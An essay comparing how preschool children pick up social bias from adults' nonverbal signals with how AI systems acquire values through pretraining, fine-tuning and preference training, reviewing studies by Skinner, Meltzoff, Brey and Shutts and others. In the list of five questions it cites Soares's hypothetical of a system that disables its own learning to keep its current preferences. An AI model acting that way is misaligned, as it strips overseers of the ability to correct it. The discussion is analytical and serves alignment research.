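# What Children's Unspoken Learning of Social Bias Suggests About Value Learning in AI

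## What it means to pick up a bias or a value without being taught

Social bias is a tendency to favour or disfavour a person because of who they are or which group they belong to. Children show it young, and psychologists have been asking how they acquire it since at least the 1920s. A similar-sounding question has since come up in artificial intelligence, because systems trained on human behaviour, writing and ratings have preferences that nobody wrote into them. Researchers in both fields speak of learning, values and bias, which makes the comparison tempting but also easy to get wrong.

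*Young Children & Implicit Racial Biases* (Meltzoff and Gilliam, 2024) reports that children have racial biases before they enter first grade, at about six. Explicit teaching is unlikely to explain this, because parents and schools seldom give lessons in racism the way they give lessons in reading. Reward does not obviously explain it either. Psychologists rarely see an adult reward a child for a racist remark, and in the United States parents and teachers often discourage such remarks outright. Meltzoff and Gilliam describe racial biases as "caught even if not explicitly taught".

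The best-known evidence that children have such biases comes from the 1940s, when Mamie Phipps Clark and Kenneth Clark showed 253 Black children, aged three to seven, four dolls that differed only in skin and hair colour. Ninety percent of the children could say which dolls were white and which were Black. When asked about their preferences, they attributed more good qualities to the dolls they saw as white and rejected the dolls they saw as Black. A later study by Rebecca Dore and colleagues asked children of five, seven and ten, most of them white, how much various small injuries would hurt another child. By seven, the children showed a weak tendency to think that a Black child would feel less pain, and by ten the tendency was strong. The age at which bias appears therefore depends on what one measures, and "before first grade" fits preferences better than beliefs about pain.

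Experience seems to matter from very early on. By three months, babies prefer to look at faces of their own racial group, a preference newborns don't show. Meltzoff and Gilliam are careful not to call this prejudice, because a preschooler's bias involves beliefs about people and behaviour towards them, and a baby's looking preference need not involve either.

Meltzoff and Gilliam propose that children learn biases by watching adults. Facial expressions, postures, gazes and tones of voice convey attitudes without stating them, and children take in the attitudes along with these nonverbal signals. Meltzoff and Gilliam contrast this with two classical accounts of childhood learning, B. F. Skinner's, in which children repeat what brings them rewards, and Jean Piaget's, in which children work out the world largely through their own discoveries. They make a strong case against deliberate instruction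 as the explanation, but a weaker one against reward, because they rely on what psychologists commonly see adults do, not on a count, and a reward as brief as an approving laugh would be easy to miss.

### Two meanings of "implicit"

The word "implicit" in that essay's title can describe how a child acquired a bias or how a researcher detected it. People often confuse the two, but either can be implicit without the other. Suppose a father tells his daughter outright that some group is dirty. He has taught her the attitude explicitly, but it may still show up later in a reaction-time test that doesn't involve stating her opinion. Suppose instead that he says nothing but stiffens whenever a member of the group comes near. She may pick up the attitude from that alone, and then tell anyone who asks whom she dislikes. *The Four Deadly Sins of Implicit Attitude Research* points out that indirect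 measures have in common only that they infer an evaluation from performance on some task, and that the person may or may not have formed that evaluation intentionally.

Implicit acquisition is learning an attitude or value that nobody taught or stated, whether or not the learner can later report it. It differs from an implicit attitude, which is one that researchers measure indirectly, for instance by reaction times, instead of by asking.

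The standard indirect measure is the Implicit Association Test, or IAT. Ratliff and Smith (2024) describe the age version in *The Implicit Association Test*. The test-taker uses two keys to sort faces and words into categories as fast and as accurately as possible. In one round, old faces and positive words share one key, while young faces and negative words share the other. The pairings then switch. Someone who sorts faster when young faces share a key with positive words gets a score that favours the young. The score is a standardised difference between average response times, so the test-taker never has to say what they think of old people.

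These scores are noisy. Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues (2021), in *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test*, report an average test-retest correlation of .50 across 58 studies, which is high enough to compare groups but too low to judge any one person. Testing young children is harder because their short attention spans force researchers to use fewer trials. The IAT also requires categories that participants already know, so researchers must first teach them about a newly invented group before testing them on it.

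Researchers also disagree about whether "implicit" means "unconscious". Morehouse and Banaji (2024), in *The Science of Implicit Race Bias*, apply the term to attitudes and stereotypes that operate without full conscious awareness or control. Greenwald and colleagues would use it only for measures, because researchers can readily agree on whether a test asks directly but find it much harder to agree on whether a mental process is automatic. Ratliff and Smith note that people can partly predict their own IAT scores, which counts against the idea that the attitudes are wholly hidden, and they emphasize whether the person intends the bias and can control it. Cognitive psychologists use "implicit learning" to mean the unconscious acquisition of statistical structure, as *Selecting for Learning Potential* describes it. An attitude could be unconscious in any of these senses and still have been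 taught explicitly.

Most of the preschool experiments, in which a child watches an adult treat one stranger warmly and another coldly, measure the result directly. Researchers ask the child which stranger she likes, and they observe which one she gives a toy to and whose actions she copies. These experiments provide evidence about implicit acquisition but little about implicit attitudes, since an indirect test might have given a different answer. *Ageist attitudes are already evident in pre‐ and early‐school children* cites a study in which Babcock and colleagues gave elementary school children an IAT about age and also had them rate pictures. The IAT showed a bias, the ratings did not, and the two sets of scores were uncorrelated. Perhaps the children had already learned to hide such opinions. A four-year-old who openly prefers one stranger to another has presumably not reached that stage,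 or sees no reason to hide that preference.

### Two senses of "value learning"

"Value learning" is ambiguous in a similar way. Broadly, it covers any process by which an AI system acquires preferences or standards from data instead of having them written in. Within that, some researchers mean a method for estimating what people want, and others mean whatever dispositions a system has picked up by the end of training.

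The first sense is the older one. LessWrong's *Value Learning* entry traces the proposal to a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey, who imagined an agent that considers many possible sets of human values, weights each by how likely it is, and takes them all into account when it acts. Soares (2015) gave the standard motivation in *The Value Learning Problem*. Nobody can write a rule that recognises cats in a video, but engineers can train a system to recognise them from labelled examples. Human values seem at least as hard to write down, so perhaps a system could learn those from examples too.

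Current work in this line is quite concrete. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try to recover explicit descriptions of values from demonstrations of behaviour, and they split the job in two. One part is to learn what each value amounts to in a given setting. They express this as a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation or action and that an agent tries to maximise. The other part is to learn how much weight a particular agent gives to each value. With two values, the agent's overall reward is

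R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂,

where R₁ and R₂ score an action by each value and the weights w₁ and w₂ belong to the agent. Two drivers might agree entirely about which roads are safe and which are fast, and still take different routes because their weights differ.

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) points out that many different values are consistent with any given behaviour, so an AI system that learns from behaviour may infer people's values inaccurately. For example, a driver who takes the slow road may care about safety, like the view, or not know about the fast one. Inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates the reward function that would explain observed behaviour, has long had this problem.

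Researchers who study language models, the systems behind chatbots, mostly use the second sense. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) define a model's value on a topic by the stances it takes. They ask the model judgement questions, such as whether a country should stop immigration, and have another model classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. They then average the probabilities of the three stances over many questions on the topic and several answers to each, and treat those averages as the model's value. This defines a value by behaviour and measures it directly, much like asking a preschooler whom she likes. It leaves open what inside the model produces the answers.

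A system can learn what people value without coming to value it itself. Soares argues that a machine clever enough to work out what its makers intended would not be motivated to do it by that understanding alone. People, for example, understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, yet they use contraceptives without guilt. Similarly, a girl may know that her mother dislikes the neighbour and still like him, or she may dislike him herself without knowing where the feeling came from. An algorithm that estimates other people's values is like the girl who knows about her mother's dislike, while a language model that has absorbed a slant from its training data is closer to the girl who has picked up the dislike herself.

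McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues reviewed 172 research articles on value alignment in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, and they say that this related term, too, is often used imprecisely.

### How a language model acquires its dispositions

A language model goes through several rounds of training and could pick up a value in any of them. The standard sequence below largely follows the description in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

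In the first stage, pretraining, developers train the model to predict how passages continue, using an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. Each time the model predicts badly, the training procedure slightly adjusts the strengths of its internal connections, and over billions or trillions of examples it learns a broad range of patterns. Bhatia and colleagues allow that the model may already pick up human values at this stage, though they study only the later ones. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that the model mainly learns to simulate many different characters during pretraining, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the helpful assistant that users meet.

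Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The examples are usually pairs of an instruction and a good response, and training on them makes the response more probable given the instruction. A developer who wants a model to read X-rays can fine-tune it on radiological images in the same way.

Training on human ratings starts from comparisons. People see two answers to the same question and choose the better one, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the usual formula for the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

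P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give one half, and a wide gap gives something near certainty. The language model then trains to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for straying too far from the model it started as. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model on the comparisons directly.

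Distillation trains one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher, which is usually larger and more capable. This can take little data. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger model.

Developers state some of the values they want a model to learn. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends its model Claude to have, and Anthropic uses the document in training. A model that holds a value because its developers wrote it down and trained towards it has been taught that value, just like the child whose father gave the lecture. Implicit acquisition in a language model is whatever it picks up beyond that, and outsiders often don't know enough about the training data to tell the two apart.

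### Five questions for comparing the two kinds of learner

When a child and an AI system both end up with a preference nobody stated, they may share only that outcome, or they may also have gotten from evidence to preference by the same kind of computation. Or the two cases may only sound alike because two groups of researchers happened to choose the same term. Five questions help to tell these possibilities apart.

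1. What signal reaches the learner? A scowl across a room, a sentence on a web page and a click on the better of two answers carry different information, even when the same attitude lies behind all three.

2. What inference does the learner make from the signal? Soares retells a parable from machine learning about a program trained to spot tanks hidden in woods. The pictures with tanks dated from a cloudy day and those without from a sunny one, and the program had learned to detect brightness. Its answers on the original pictures were excellent.

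3. What does the learner bring to the task? Two learners can receive the same signal and draw different conclusions from it because of what they already knew or were already disposed to do.

4. How far does the learning generalise? A preference might stay with the one person it began with, or spread to everyone who looks like that person. A stance on one question might stay put or colour a whole topic.

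5. Can the learner notice what it has learned, and correct it? These are separate abilities, and being able to do it is no guarantee of being inclined to. Soares imagines a system that can foresee that more training data would lower its rating of the outcomes it now rates highest. If it simply takes whatever action it currently rates best, it may disable the part of itself that learns.

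## Experiments that create a new preference in preschool children

By the time a child is old enough for psychologists to question, she has been watching adults for years. If a four-year-old is wary of some group of people, it is very hard to tell whether she got this from her mother, from television or from her own experience. Researchers avoid this problem by staging the adult behaviour themselves. They show the child (the observer) an actor, who displays a bias, and one or more targets, who receive it. Then they test the child.

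Luigi Castelli, Cristina De Dea and Drew Nesdale published an early experiment of this kind in 2008. They showed White Italian children aged three to six a film in which a White actor talked with a Black actor. Jurasińska, Bukowski and Białecka-Pikul (2019), who later adapted the method in *The Child as an Observer*, explain that the Italian team varied the White actor's words and body language separately. The words were friendly or neutral, and the body language was relaxed or distant, with little eye contact. Distant body language lowered the children's opinion of the Black actor whatever the White actor said. In another experiment, children who had seen the distant version also thought less well of a Black person who had not appeared in the film.

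However, White Italian children of that age already tend to be biased against Black people, so the film may have brought out a bias they already had. To show that watching can create a preference, researchers need targets the child has no opinion about yet.

### Two women in coloured shirts

*"Catching" Social Bias* (Skinner, Meltzoff and Olson, 2017) used strangers for this reason. Each child watched a film of about 30 seconds twice. It showed four women of the same race, two of whom were the targets, one in a black shirt and one in a dark red shirt. First, an actor stood between the targets and said "hi" to each. Another actor then took her place, greeted each target, and gave each an identical coloured egg. The actors used the same words for both targets, but they smiled at one, leaned towards her and spoke warmly. They scowled at the other, leaned away from her, spoke coldly and seemed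 reluctant to hand over the egg. Both targets reacted in the same nearly neutral way. The researchers varied which shirt the favoured woman wore and which side she stood on, so neither could explain the results.

The final sample was 67 children aged four and five. The experimenter first asked each child which woman they liked better, and whether they liked her a little better or a lot better. The child then pointed to the woman who should get a stuffed toy.

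The other two tests measured imitation, since children tend to copy people they like. In another film with the same warm and cold treatment, one target called an odd wooden block a "snegg" and the other called it a "hoon". The child then had to say what the block was. In the last test, one target put a purple cone on her head and the other pretended to drink from it. The experimenter then handed the cone to the child and asked her to show what to do with it.

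A second experiment, with 81 children, repeated most of this and added questions about each target's "best friend". The researchers preregistered it by publicly filing their design and planned analysis in advance. The table gives the percentage of children who chose the warmly treated woman or, in the friend questions, her friend. Random choices would average 50 percent, and p is the probability that they would produce a result at least as lopsided as the one observed.

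| Measure | First experiment (67 children) | Second experiment (81 children) |
|---|---|---|
| Liked her better | 67% (p = .007) | 75% (p < .001) |
| Gave her the toy | 66% (p = .014) | 69% (p = .001) |
| Used her word for the block | 63% (p = .050) | 62% (p = .045) |
| Copied her action with the cone | 57% (p = .328) | – |
| Liked her friend better | – | 56% (p = .374) |
| Copied her friend's action | – | 62% (p = .045) |

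Two-thirds sounds like a lot until one remembers that guessing gives a half. Suppose that the film leads a share s of the children to choose the warmly treated woman, and that the rest guess. The expected score is then

s + (1 − s)/2,

and a score of 67 percent puts s at about a third. The 75 percent in the second experiment puts it at a half. This is a crude model, because it leaves out any child who sided with the badly treated woman, but it gives a better sense of scale than the raw percentages do. Most children in the first experiment may have learned nothing from the film that changed their choice.

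The results for the wooden block are also fragile. In either experiment, one more child choosing the other word would have raised p above the usual .05 threshold. But the two samples gave almost the same percentage, which is reassuring. The cone test showed no reliable effect in the first experiment, and the second experiment did not repeat it with the original targets. Skinner, Meltzoff and Olson also added up all four choices in the first experiment. On average, children picked the warmly treated woman 2.52 times, compared with the 2 expected from guessing. That is about half a standard deviation above chance (d = 0.52), usually considered a medium-sized effect.

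At the end, the experimenter showed each child a picture of one of the actors and asked which target that actor liked better. The researchers excluded children who answered wrong, reasoning that the bias was obvious and that anyone who missed it had probably not been paying attention. This removed 10 of the 81 children recruited for the first experiment and 17 of the 107 recruited for the second. Including them weakened the effects slightly but did not reverse any. The researchers had also started recruiting three-year-olds, but stopped because these children struggled with the tasks and often didn't pick up the bias.

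So every child included in the main analysis could say whom the actor preferred. This still fits the definition of implicit acquisition, because nobody told the children whom to like. But it doesn't support the stronger idea that the children were unaware of the actor's bias, since they had noticed it or at least could work it out when asked.

### From one person to her group

Preferring one stranger to another is very different from prejudice. In the second 2017 experiment, the experimenter told the children before the film that one target was in "the dark-red group" and the other in "the black group". After the film, she introduced each target's best friend, who belonged to the same group as the target.

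The evidence that the bias spread to the friends is weak. Asked which friend they liked best, 45 children chose the friend of the warmly treated woman and 36 chose the other, a split that chance could easily produce. They did copy her friend's action more often. Across the two measures, children favoured her friend in an average of 1.17 choices out of 2, a small but statistically significant effect (d = 0.25). The University of Washington's press release reported that children favoured the friend, which is true of the combined score but misleading about liking. Imitation showed the weaker effect for the targets but the stronger effect for their friends. Skinner, Meltzoff and Olson thought this difference might well be noise.

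The friends pose a further difficulty because each one also belonged to the target's group. A child might reasonably expect an unpleasant person to have unpleasant friends without holding any view of the group.

*Acquiring group bias* (Skinner, Olson and Meltzoff, 2020) addressed this with two more preregistered experiments with preschoolers, one on small groups and one on large ones. The children again saw one target treated warmly and another treated coldly. According to Meltzoff and Gilliam, they then saw pictures of new people wearing the same colours as the targets. The researchers asked the children whom they liked, observed whom they imitated, and told them that a game needed another player, to see which group they would pick from. The children tended to like, imitate and want to play with people who looked like the warmly treated target.

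For the large groups, the researchers invented two places, Blackpine and Redvale, and told the children that one target came from each. In her blog post about the work, also called *Acquiring Group Bias*, Skinner reports that children favoured the place whose one representative had been treated more warmly. They also tended to prefer its people's word for an unfamiliar object and were more interested in meeting them. The University of Georgia, in *Nonverbal signals can create bias against larger groups*, described these results as the first to show that nonverbal signals can create new biases towards whole groups. That description seems fair to both papers, given how little the experiments with best friends had shown.

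A child who extends what they learned about one woman to everyone in Redvale has generalised a long way from very little evidence. But the experimenters made this generalisation easy. They introduced each stranger by her group and gave the children almost nothing else to tell the strangers apart. In real life, a person who is treated coldly has an age, an accent, a haircut and a history with the person being cold, and a child watching would have to decide which of these mattered.

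*Mimicking Others' Nonverbal Signals is Associated with Increased Attitude Contagion*, a later reanalysis by Skinner, Osnaya and colleagues, gives the best estimate of the basic effect. It pooled the available recordings from all four experiments, which covered 283 children. Sixty-three percent preferred the warmly treated target, and 62 percent gave her the toy. These figures are lower than in 2017, possibly because this sample seems to have kept the children who misread the film. On the crude model above, the film swayed about a quarter of the children. This is a fairly secure estimate of this film's effect, but all four experiments came from the same researchers and began in nearly the same way.

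### A teacher's nod against a pupil's reading

*Children use nonverbal cues from an adult to evaluate peers* (Brey and Shutts, 2018) looked at beliefs instead of liking. In the first study, 96 children aged five and six watched short films of a teacher listening to two pupils read aloud. The children saw only the backs of the pupils' heads. Both readings came from one recording with the pitch altered, so neither pupil read better. The teacher looked at one pupil with a neutral expression. She gave the other pupil a single signal: a smile, a nod, a touch on the shoulder or a shake of the head. Each child saw 20 films, five for each signal. After every film, a third of the children said which pupil was smarter, a third said which was nicer and a third said which was stronger.

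Smiles, nods and headshakes affected the answers to all three questions. A touch made a pupil seem nicer but not smarter or stronger, perhaps because the children took it to mean that the pupil needed help. The effect on strength is strange because the experimenters had defined "strong" as being good at lifting heavy things, and a teacher's nod during a reading lesson is no evidence of that. Brey and Shutts interpret this as a halo effect, in which a good impression of somebody affects unrelated judgements about them. They also note that their design may have inflated the effect. A child asked 20 times who is stronger, with only the teacher's reactions to go on, may well end up using them. Even so, the effect was weaker for strength than for intelligence.

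In their second study, Brey and Shutts made the teacher's reactions conflict with the pupils' performance. Thirty-two new children heard one pupil read fluently while the other paused after every word. When the teacher stayed neutral towards both, 22 of the 32 said that the fluent reader was smarter. Only 5 did when she smiled at the halting reader, 4 when she nodded at the halting reader, and 4 when she shook her head at the fluent one.

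These are far bigger effects than the ones in Skinner's experiments, but I is not obvious that they are effects of the same kind.

Who is smarter is a question of fact, and a teacher is a sensible authority on it. A teacher who shakes her head at someone reading aloud has usually heard a mistake, and a five-year-old who cannot check the passage has some reason to trust her. The children also had no firm opinion for the teacher to overturn, since their preference for the fluent reader was barely distinguishable from chance (p = .050). Brey and Shutts suggest that older children might see a smile at a struggling reader as encouragement and draw no conclusion about who is smarter.

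### How much the designs can show

Skinner, Meltzoff and Olson acknowledge that scowling at someone while handing her a toy is not subtle. This matters because their explanation of prejudice is mostly about adults who would never voice a bias and presumably try not to show it on their faces either. Brey and Shutts come closer to everyday life, since their teacher gives only one signal and is otherwise neutral.

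In work they presented at a conference, Ben Morris and Alex Shaw tested an even fainter signal, an adult's hesitation. Children aged four to nine heard a boy ask for a toy and an adult agree to buy it, either smoothly or with some surprise and hesitation. The children then guessed which toy he had asked for. By the age of six or seven, 38 percent of those who heard the hesitation guessed a toy that went against gender stereotypes, compared with 12 percent of those who heard the smooth reply. In a second experiment, an adult from an invented alien group hesitated over one child's choice of hat, and children of all ages guessed that an alien whom others teased was wearing that hat. Children evidently use faint signals to work out what adults expect, but these experiments did not test whether such signals also change whom a child likes.

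Forced choices are also hard to interpret. A child who has to point at one of two women cannot say that she likes both. If she points at the one who was treated warmly, she may have come to like that woman or to dislike the other, and only the dislike looks much like prejudice. Brey and Shutts's neutral comparisons help separate the two, at least for judgements of ability and character. Children rated a pupil who got a smile above one who got a neutral look, and a pupil who got a neutral look above one who got a headshake, so positive and negative signals each have an effect on their own. The headshake had the larger effect (d = 0.48 compared with the smile).

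Skinner, Osnaya and colleagues found a similar asymmetry when they coded the children's facial expressions. Children who more often frowned or scowled along with the actors were more likely to prefer the warmly treated woman, while smiling along did not reliably predict preference. This correlation could arise if attentive children both copied more scowls and learned more from the film.

The children also had little at stake in their choices. The toy belonged to the experimenter, so a child who gave it away lost nothing, and no child had to play with the person they picked for the game. A child may even have treated the questions as a quiz about the film and pointed to the woman who seemed from the film to be the right answer. The imitation tests partly guard against this, because they don't involve questions about liking, but they also showed the weakest effects.

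These experiments also don't show that the preference lasts. In the 2017 study, children answered questions straight after the film. *Acquiring Social Bias in Early Childhood* (Meltzoff, 2021) lists two open questions: how long such biases last, and whether a parent or another child would have the same effect as an unfamiliar adult. A study of spoken messages, summarised by the Society for Research in Child Development (SRCD), provides some evidence on duration. Children heard someone on a video call make negative claims about an unfamiliar group. The effects on older children lasted at least two weeks, but the messages had little or no effect on children aged four and five, the ages at which Skinner's films worked. Perhaps young children learn more readily from what adults do than from what they say, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

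Outside the laboratory, the evidence points more towards words than nonverbal signals. *Childhood Experiences and Intergroup Biases Among Children* (Skinner and Meltzoff, 2019) reviewed the experiences associated with more or less bias in childhood. The only one it found to be reliably associated with more bias was hearing overt messages about conflict with other groups or about those groups' hostility. This doesn't rule out an effect of nonverbal signals, which are much harder to record in daily family life than to stage in a film.

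The hardest question is what the child infers. If she sees two women scowl at the same stranger, she may guess that the stranger has done something nasty and that the women know about it. The film makes this quite a reasonable guess, because the two actors agree about the stranger and are both pleasant to somebody else, so they are not simply bad-tempered. A child who reasons this way is treating the actors' behaviour as evidence about the target rather than absorbing their feelings, and her conclusion would often be right. But she has made a misattribution if she credits a preference to the target's behaviour when it came from the actors' own bias. Pointing at a photograph looks the same whether a child has absorbed the actors' feelings or drawn a conclusion about the target. One way to find out is to ask children why the actor behaved as she did.

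### Results from other research groups

In *Children's and Adults' Detection of Social Biases*, Lu, Lane and colleagues showed slideshows to 79 children aged four to ten and to 36 adults. The main character treated members of one invented group kindly in six scenes and members of another badly in six more. In one example, she was a restaurant server who greeted Zarpies and took their orders but ignored Flurps. After each unkind act, the researchers asked the participant to explain it.

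Only 41 percent of the youngest children, aged four to six, ever explained her behaviour by a bias, for instance by saying that she didn't like Flurps. Ninety percent of the older children and all of the adults did. More than half of those who mentioned a bias did so after a single unkind act.

Somers (2026), in *By age 7, most children quickly spotted social biases*, reports that participants were as willing to befriend members of the mistreated group after the slideshows as before. Their opinion of the main character fell in every age group. These results surprised the researchers, who knew of the earlier experiments. One possible reason is that repeatedly asking children why she acted that way directs their attention to her faults. Ignoring a customer is also plainly rude, whereas a scowl could be deserved.

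The Polish study by Jurasińska and colleagues is a closer test of the original idea, and it also failed to find the main effect. In it, 175 children aged five to seven from nursery schools in Cracow watched a man from a red team talk with a man from a yellow team. Half saw a firm handshake, a friendly voice and good eye contact, while the others saw a limp handshake, folded arms and an averted gaze. The researchers had also put some children on one of the two teams to test whether belonging to a group changed what they learned.

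The children noticed the difference in the red man's attitude to the yellow man, rating it at 3.43 on a four-point scale in the warm version and 2.83 in the cold one, and they expected him to treat another yellow player similarly. But their own liking for the yellow man was much the same in both conditions (p = .401), as was their liking for another member of his team (p = .669). As in the slideshow study, they liked the actor himself less when he was cold (2.98) than when he was warm (3.33). Team membership did not reliably change the effect of his manner. In an exploratory analysis, girls liked the yellow man less after the cold version, but boys did not. This finding needs a new study before anyone relies on it, because the difference between the sexes had p = .046 and the paper reports several other comparisons.

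This was not a direct replication. Each child saw only one target, treated either warmly or coldly, and rated him on a scale. Most ratings were fairly high, which may reflect a habit of being nice about people. A child with that habit will not show a bias unless she has to choose between people. Each condition also had fewer than 90 children, so the study could have missed a small effect. Still, it shows that children can understand an adult's bias without adopting it.

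The number of actors may be part of the explanation. Skinner's children saw two adults agree about a stranger, while the Polish children and Lane's participants each watched one person behave badly, and blamed that person. Children may decide that one scowling adult is just unpleasant, but that a woman two adults scowl at has something wrong with her. Castelli's result fits this explanation less well, since a single White actor was enough to lower children's opinion of a Black one, though those children may already have been biased. An experiment that kept Skinner's film and questions and changed only the number of actors could test this fairly easily.

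## Experiments on social referencing, imitation and statistical learning

Skinner's films changed which stranger some preschool children preferred, but they don't show how. Developmental psychologists had already studied three processes that could explain the change. In social referencing, a child uses another person's emotional reaction to decide how to treat something unfamiliar. In imitation, she watches another person's action and then reproduces it, or the goal behind it. In statistical learning, she picks up regularities from how often things occur together, without instruction. Each process requires different abilities and predicts a somewhat different response to a film in which adults are warm to one stranger and cold to another. Most of the evidence comes from studies of babies with toys, so applying it to preschoolers' responses to people involves some guesswork.

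### Social referencing

A child who learns this way has to see an emotional expression, recognise it as positive or negative, and work out what it is about. She then infers something about that thing, for instance that it is dangerous.

The most famous demonstration is a 1985 "visual cliff" study by James Sorce and colleagues. The cliff was a 30-centimetre drop under safety glass, so babies could see the edge but couldn't fall. *Decisions at the Brink* (Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph, 2016) reports that twelve-month-olds who could crawl started on one side while their mothers stood on the other, holding a happy or fearful expression without speaking or gesturing. Seventy-four percent of the babies crossed when their mother looked happy, and none crossed when she looked fearful.

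Karasik and colleagues think this result is weaker than its fame suggests. Eleven of the 17 babies in the fear condition went over the edge before coming back, and would have fallen without the glass. Most babies didn't look at their mothers before crossing. About 40 percent of the babies dropped out of the study, possibly because their mothers' frozen faces upset them. The drop was also a questionable choice, because social referencing is usually defined as happening only when the child is unsure, and most crawlers of that age treat a real drop of 30 centimetres as plainly risky.

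Later work supports that part of the definition. When researchers reduced the drop to a few centimetres, nearly three-quarters of babies didn't consult their caregiver at all, and the rest crossed even if she seemed afraid, according to *Visual Cliff Experiment*, a teaching page from the University of Washington's Institute for Learning & Brain Sciences (I-LABS). Karasik and colleagues review experiments with adjustable slopes that had similar results. Eighteen-month-olds followed their mothers' advice on slopes at the limit of their ability and ignored it on slopes that were clearly safe or clearly impossible. When researchers put them in slippery Teflon-soled shoes, they began to take advice on shallow slopes too. Babies who had only just learned to walk often marched over the edge of a 50-degree slope while their mothers told them not to.

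The strangers in Skinner's film are very ambiguous, since they stand still, look neutral and differ mainly in shirt colour. Social referencing therefore predicts that the film should sway children, but less so when it shows somebody they already know. It also predicts that the scowls should affect children more than the smiles. In the experiments with toys, babies who see a neutral expression often behave like those who see a happy one, so most of the effect comes from the negative reactions. The forced choices in Skinner's experiments can't test whether scowls have the larger effect.

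A mother at a visual cliff, however, is communicating with her baby, whereas nobody in Skinner's film pays the child any attention. Two older studies of babies and strangers suggest that this difference could matter. In one, which Saul Feinman and Michael Lewis published in 1983, ten-month-olds were less wary of a stranger if their mother had spoken warmly to them about this person, but not if she had merely greeted the stranger warmly in front of them. In the other, 15-month-olds were friendlier towards a stranger they had seen in a pleasant interaction than towards one whom everybody had ignored. That study had no neutral interaction for comparison, so the babies may just have been avoiding the person their mothers had ignored.

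### Watching anger directed at someone else

In *Emotional Eavesdropping*, Repacholi and Meltzoff (2007) tested whether babies learn from an emotional exchange that doesn't involve them. Ninety-six 18-month-olds sat on a parent's lap and watched an experimenter pull a toy dumbbell apart, flatten a collapsible cup, or press a recessed button with a stick to sound a buzzer. After the experimenter had demonstrated an action twice, another woman came in, sat down with a magazine and watched the third demonstration. She then either told the experimenter angrily that the action was aggravating and annoying or made a comment in a neutral tone. The researchers chose words that babies of that age don't usually know, so that her tone and facial expression would convey the message.

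The woman then went quiet and put on a neutral expression, and the baby got the object for 20 seconds. In a third condition, she had been angry but left the room before the baby got the object. Each baby repeated this with all three objects, so they could copy between zero and three actions.

Babies copied an average of 1.69 actions when the angry woman stayed, 2.28 when the neutral woman stayed, and 2.78 when the angry woman had left. They took about five seconds to touch the object if the woman had been angry and was still there, compared with less than one second in the other conditions. In a second experiment, with 72 more babies, the woman always stayed in the room but either faced the babies or turned her back. After she had been angry, the babies copied an average of 1.67 actions if she was facing them and 2.71 if she had turned away.

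These results count strongly against emotional contagion, the idea that babies catch an adult's mood. A baby who had caught a bad mood would still have been in it after the woman turned around. The babies' faces also showed no more negative emotion during angry exchanges than during neutral ones. However, coders rated the faces on a three-point scale every two seconds and could easily have missed mild unease.

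Repacholi and Meltzoff prefer the explanation that babies understood what the anger was about and expected more anger if they did the same thing. They leave open whether the babies understood that a woman with her back turned can't see them, or just responded to a visible face. I think the second possibility deserves more weight than they give it.

A baby who has linked a woman's face with trouble will hesitate when the face is in view and relax when it isn't, even if the baby has no idea what the woman can see.

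On either reading, the babies were being prudent and had not come to share the woman's opinion. Once she was gone, they happily pulled the dumbbell apart. Repacholi and Meltzoff (2018) later drew this distinction themselves. In social referencing, babies use emotions to learn about objects, while in eavesdropping they use them to predict what a person will do. The actors in Skinner's film could not see whom the child gave the toy to, so a child who had learned only to avoid annoying them would have had no reason to favour either woman, unless the child thought the experimenter shared the actors' view. The film therefore seems to have led some children to evaluate the women in a way that didn't depend on who was watching, which the eavesdropping experiments don't show.

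### What a teacher's surprise implies

A scowl is already negative, so a child can form a bad opinion of its target without thinking about the scowler's mind. To interpret surprise, the child has to consider what the surprised person expected. In *When Success Is Surprising*, Asaba, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked children to compare two pupils who did equally well or equally badly at the same task, such as solving a maths problem or kicking a ball into a goal. The teacher looked surprised at only one pupil's result.

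If two pupils both succeed and only one surprises their teacher, that pupil is probably worse at maths, because she had expected him to fail. If both fail, the one who surprises her is probably better. Adults made these inferences more than 90 percent of the time in both cases. Children aged six to eight showed the same pattern, which grew stronger with age, but four- and five-year-olds as a group did not. When the teacher was surprised by something irrelevant, the pattern became much weaker in the older children, so they weren't just reacting to a surprised face.

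Children can't reach these answers by simply transferring the teacher's good or bad feeling to the pupil, because the same expression counts against a pupil in one case and in his favour in the other. They have to infer what the teacher expected from the reaction, and then infer the pupil's ability. They also have to assume that the teacher's expectations are sound. If the teacher underestimates girls, a child who reasons correctly from the teacher's surprise will come to underestimate them too.

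This sort of inference is probably beyond most of the four- and five-year-olds in Skinner's experiments. They may still have reasoned about the scowls, since it is easier to see that somebody dislikes a person than to work out what she expected of him. The task also relied on more than nonverbal signals, because the experimenter told the children whether the teacher was surprised, to make sure they had understood.

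### Natural pedagogy

Csibra and Gergely's theory of natural pedagogy (*Natural pedagogy*, 2009) offers a reason why it might matter whether an adult addresses the child. A single experience involves one occasion, one place and one set of objects, so a learner normally needs many experiences before she can safely generalise. Communication lets her generalise from fewer. If I show you how to open a milk carton, you learn how to open that kind of carton, not just this one, because you assume that I chose to show you something useful.

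Csibra and Gergely propose that babies are prepared to learn this way before they understand language. A baby recognizes that somebody is communicating with her from what they call ostensive signals, such as eye contact and the sing-song speech that adults use with babies. She then expects the adult to refer to something and expects what she learns about it to hold generally. These expectations can also change what a child copies. Toddlers who watch an adult make a toy mouse hop into a house usually just put the mouse in the house. If the adult first tells them that the mouse lives there, they copy the hopping more often, apparently because they assume that the adult must be trying to show them something new.

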